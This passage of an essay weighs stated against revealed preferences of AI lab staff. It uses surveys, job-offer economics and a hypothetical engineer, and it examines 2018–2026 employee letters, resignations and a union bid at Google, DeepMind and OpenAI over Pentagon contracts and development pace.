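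In their written reasons, some experts also said that race pressure and the advantage of moving first make the most severe risks more likely. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to invest in safety loses ground to its competitors, while the benefits go to society at large. This is why being the only one to slow down ranks last for both Judith and Omar in the payoff table.

The ratings are still weak evidence of what lab staff feel. Panelists qualified by working or publishing on AI and its risks, and they came from universities, governments and civil society as well as industry. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and Saeri and colleagues caution that panelists may be especially worried about their own subjects. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

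The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent is hard to interpret because "competitive dynamics" covers both companies and governments. If the experts had American companies in mind, they may have believed that a domestic law would remove much of the danger. If they were thinking of governments, they must have expected rival countries to cooperate.

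## Whether people act on what they say

Surveys record what people say they want or would do, known as their stated preferences. Salaries, petitions and resignations are evidence of revealed preferences, meaning what people's choices imply they want.

Suppose Judith, the invented engineer, sincerely answers in a questionnaire that she would resign if her lab released a model without enough testing. She loses nothing by saying so. When such a release comes, she has a mortgage, shares that she'll lose if she leaves before March, and a visa that depends on her employer. Her manager also has some plausible arguments, which the questionnaire didn't mention, that the testing was enough, and she stays.

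Her choices can also be misleading. If no other employer could get her a visa, staying at the lab shows little about what she thinks of it. She may also misjudge her own motives. She believes she joined for the computing power, but nobody offered her the same computers at a university salary, so she doesn't know whether she would have accepted.

### What a job offer can reveal

Suppose one lab offers Judith $1 million a year, another offers her $700,000, and she takes the second job. Let v₁ and v₂ be the yearly value to her, in dollars, of everything about the two jobs except the pay. Her choice implies that

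700,000 + v₂ ≥ 1,000,000 + v₁

so v₂ − v₁ is at least 300,000. She values the difference between the jobs at $300,000 a year or more.

Her choice doesn't show why she chose the second lab. She may believe in its mission, want to work with an old colleague there, or expect its shares to do better. If she expects those shares to bring her $400,000 a year more than the first lab's would, she isn't giving up any money, and she could even like the second lab's mission less. If the second lab was the only one that could arrange a visa, she had only one offer she could accept.

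An engineer who takes the $1 million job shows only that she values the other lab's advantages at no more than $300,000. She might value them at $290,000, and so care a great deal about the mission, yet still make the same choice. Counter-offers would narrow the range. If the first lab raised its offer to $1.2 million and Judith still declined, the minimum estimate of what the other lab's advantages are worth to her would rise to $500,000.

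People in ordinary jobs often turn down higher pay too. *Wage Dispersion and Search Behavior*, a study in labour economics, estimates that for a particular job seeker, an offer one standard deviation above average in pay would pay about 27 percent more, while an offer one standard deviation better in everything besides pay would be worth about as much as a 40 percent raise. An engineer who accepts less money to work at a lab known for caution may therefore have ordinary reasons, such as a shorter commute.

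### Whether scientists pay to be scientists

Researchers can learn more by comparing many people's job offers. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) used offers made to postdoctoral biologists to test whether they accepted lower pay to do academic-style science, which includes publishing their results.

Comparing the salaries of scientists who publish with those of scientists who don't would not show how much pay they give up to publish, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose Ana, a brilliant biologist, can earn $90,000 at a company that lets her publish or $120,000 at one that doesn't. Ben, a less sought-after biologist, has the same choice at $60,000 or $80,000. Publishing would cost either of them a quarter of the higher salary. But if Ana chooses to publish and Ben doesn't, a salary survey would show the publishing scientist earning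 $10,000 more, as if publishing raised pay.

Stern therefore compared different offers to the same person. In simplified form, the method assumes that

log(wageᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + b × Sᵢⱼ + error

where wageᵢⱼ is what employer j offers person i, and Sᵢⱼ measures how far the job lets that person do science. The term aᵢ covers whatever makes person i valuable to every employer, such as talent. It is the same in all of that person's offers, so it disappears when we subtract one offer from another. What remains is b, the effect of science on pay.

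In his 1999 working paper, Stern found that firms that let researchers publish offered about 25 percent less pay on average. The gap remained when he left out academic jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

This method controls for differences between people better than for differences between jobs. If the companies that allow publishing also tend to have shorter hours, some of the discount may reflect the hours rather than the freedom to publish. But a company may also let its scientists publish because this gives it earlier access to discoveries it can sell, and it may share the profit with them as higher pay. The discount would then understate how much scientists value publishing.

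The average also doesn't apply to everyone. A biologist who doesn't care about publishing can take the higher offer and pay nothing.

Researchers could repeat the study with engineers who had offers from several frontier labs, to see whether labs with stricter safety policies can hire the same person for less. If so, that would be better evidence than a questionnaire that engineers value caution. But the researchers would have to estimate the value of each lab's shares, and for a private company the error in that estimate could easily be larger than the effect they were looking for.

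### What CSET's respondents had done

CSET's survey included a question about past behaviour, which is harder to exaggerate than a prediction. Aiken and colleagues asked 72 AI professionals whether concerns about working with the Department of Defense had ever affected where they worked, which projects they took on or which colleagues they worked with, or had led them to speak out or discourage others from a project. These concerns had most often affected where people worked and which projects they chose.

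Counts of protesters leave out people who turn down jobs because they object to military work. If these people avoid companies that do such work, the staff of those companies will look more comfortable with it than AI professionals in general.

Even an answer about the past depends on memory and self-image. An engineer who turned down a job at a defence contractor because of its politics and the low pay may remember only the politics. Another may have no such decision to report because no defence contractor approached her.

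Respondents who would oppose their employer's bid for a defence contract mostly expected to avoid the project quietly. Telling a superior about their concerns was also one of the more common answers, but few expected to resign or protest. CSET's list of actions included more ways to oppose a bid than to support it, so simply counting the actions people chose would exaggerate the opposition.

Among respondents who knew who funded their projects, 56 percent said the source was at least moderately important in deciding whether to work on one. It mattered more to people who felt negative about defence work than to people who felt positive, by roughly the difference between "very" and "moderately" important. But engineers can't refuse Pentagon funding they don't know about, and only 17 percent of respondents always knew who funded their projects.

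Respondents also disagreed about whether their input mattered to their company's funding decisions, with 46 percent saying it did and 35 percent saying it didn't. Someone who thinks it doesn't might keep quiet about a contract she dislikes because she expects her employer to ignore her.

### Letters and resignations over military work

Project Maven is the best-known case in which employees got what they asked for. About 4,000 people signed the 2018 letter and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google let the contract lapse and said it would not support AI for weapons. That same year, some Microsoft employees asked the company to withdraw from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, but it stayed in and won.

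The table compares the Maven letter with later ones. The shares for Google as a whole are based on headcounts reported by its parent company, Alphabet, of about 85,000 in early 2018 and about 183,000 at the end of 2024.

| Letter | Signatories | Share of workforce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 5% | Google did not renew the contract |
| Google DeepMind, against military contracts, May 2024 | Nearly 200 | About 5% of DeepMind | No decisive action by the time the press reported it |
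| Google and OpenAI staff, early 2026 | Over 600 | — | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| Google, against classified work, April 2026 | Over 560, later about 1,000 | About 0.5% | Google signed the deal |

The DeepMind figures come from TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* and imply a workforce of about 4,000 in 2024.

The joint letter appeared during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports that the signatories accused the government of playing the companies off against each other so that each would fear being left behind. They asked Google and OpenAI to put competition aside and refuse the Pentagon's terms together. The fear was that an American rival would sign first, so the race pressure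 was commercial, with the Pentagon as the customer.

OpenAI signed its own deal the same day. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff dissent, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee followed. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff protest may have contributed to this, but customers were also leaving.

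In April, Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. According to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, they argued that Google couldn't otherwise know how the military was using its technology, or stop it. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) described the signatories as AI researchers. But NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* reports that about two-fifths came from DeepMind and a similar share from the cloud division. With 560 signatories, that is about 225 people from DeepMind, or about 6 percent of its staff if it had stayed the same size since 2024.

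Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. The deal says the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan (2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*) that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect this. Nolan also reported that DeepMind's British staff launched a bid in May to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab.

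In June, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director had resigned over the contracts. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned the same month after trying to prevent the deal. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October, according to Financial Express's *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Kirsch thought that Google's oversight was too weak for classified military work and that current models weren't robust enough.

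These events fit CSET's survey fairly well, since few people resigned and more signed letters. They don't show whether people avoided the project, which was the survey's more common prediction, because engineers who move to another team don't usually announce it publicly.

### Departures over safety and pace

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori with a "wave" of researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. A wave could mean ten people or a hundred. Labs also lose staff for other reasons, and if a lab of 4,000 people loses a tenth of its staff each year, ten resignations over safety would be one in forty of that year's departures.

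Liguori's departure could reasonably count as both a "defence" and a "pace" departure. She left mainly because of Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries, but her resignation letter also called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as AI became more powerful. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, and the New York Times reported that this put shares worth about $1.7 million at risk. His freedom to criticise OpenAI was therefore worth at least about $1.7 million to him if he was certain of losing the shares, or at least about $850,000 if he thought the chance was one in two. OpenAI later said that it wouldn't take the shares back.

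Most departures are much harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that John Jumper and two other prominent engineers had left DeepMind for Anthropic. They might have approved of Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms or its reputation for caution. The same article also describes burnout at DeepMind and staff fears that power was moving from London to California, which Google disputes. They might have left for any of these reasons, or for more money.

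### Do people who stay mean what they say?

People who call their lab reckless and keep working there may still mean what they say, because believing that a lab is reckless doesn't always lead someone to leave.

The best reply is that leaving is costly and may not help. Suppose Judith earns $700,000 and could earn $300,000 elsewhere. Staying shows that she would rather put up with the lab's conduct than lose $400,000 a year, but the conduct could still bother her a great deal. If she thinks she can make the lab safer from inside, staying doesn't put any limit on how much it bothers her, because her concern is a reason to stay.

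Liguori's case shows that people can act on their objections well before they resign. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal in April 2026, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She also criticised the company's response in the press while still an employee. She resigned in October, so a count of leavers in September would have wrongly suggested that she didn't mean what she said.

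Turner also stayed while he thought he could change the outcome. By his account, he spent two months trying to stop the deal, and senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign one. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he writes that he could no longer stay in good conscience once Google signed.

The suspicion is stronger when someone made a specific promise. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Turner argued in Transformer that the pledge required Dean to threaten to resign over the Pentagon deal, and guessed that he hadn't, though any such conversations would have been private. Turner thought a signer who stays should at least explain how staying is consistent with the pledge. Dean left Google that summer, and Turner added a note welcoming this as honouring the pledge, while admitting that no public information connects the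 departure to the deal. If Dean left for another reason, neither his staying nor his departure shows how committed he was to the pledge.

Easy actions are often a better test of sincerity than hard ones. Finding out who funds a project might take one email, yet most of CSET's respondents didn't usually know. If Judith says that military use of her model troubles her but has never asked whether the military uses it, her not asking is stronger evidence against her sincerity than her not resigning.

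### Do protesters speak for the rest?

The signatures on these protest letters can't show what other employees think, and neither can those on "Pacing the Frontier". DeepMind staff largely coordinated the April 2026 letter, which may be one reason so many of its signatures came from DeepMind.

But we can't assume that people who didn't sign support the contracts either. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some staff hadn't heard of the letter, and that many didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them. Liguori said her colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google says it forbids retaliation and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns, but people who don't trust these policies will keep quiet even if they work.

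So the best case for the protesters is that they represent more people than they can persuade to sign. In 2020, 24 percent of CSET's respondents felt negative about defence work. If the same share of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff had felt that way in 2024, there would have been about 960 objectors, but only 200 people, or 5 percent of staff, signed the letter. The letter is therefore compatible with much wider opposition, but it is equally compatible with more staff feeling positive than negative, as CSET's respondents did.

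The fall in signatures at Google, from about 4,000 in 2018 to about 1,000 in 2026, doesn't show that fewer people objected. Employees decide whether to sign partly based on whether they think it will work, so someone equally opposed to military work in both years might have signed the first letter and thought the second pointless. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened staff, and that Google has since closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff had used to organise. Google could also point out in 2026 that its rivals had accepted similar terms.

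A secret ballot of all staff would be much better evidence than a letter, because staff afraid to sign a letter could answer and the organisers couldn't choose whom to ask. The union campaign at DeepMind could lead to a similar vote. But a vote for a union wouldn't only reflect opposition to the Pentagon contracts, since an engineer who supports them might still want protection from layoffs.
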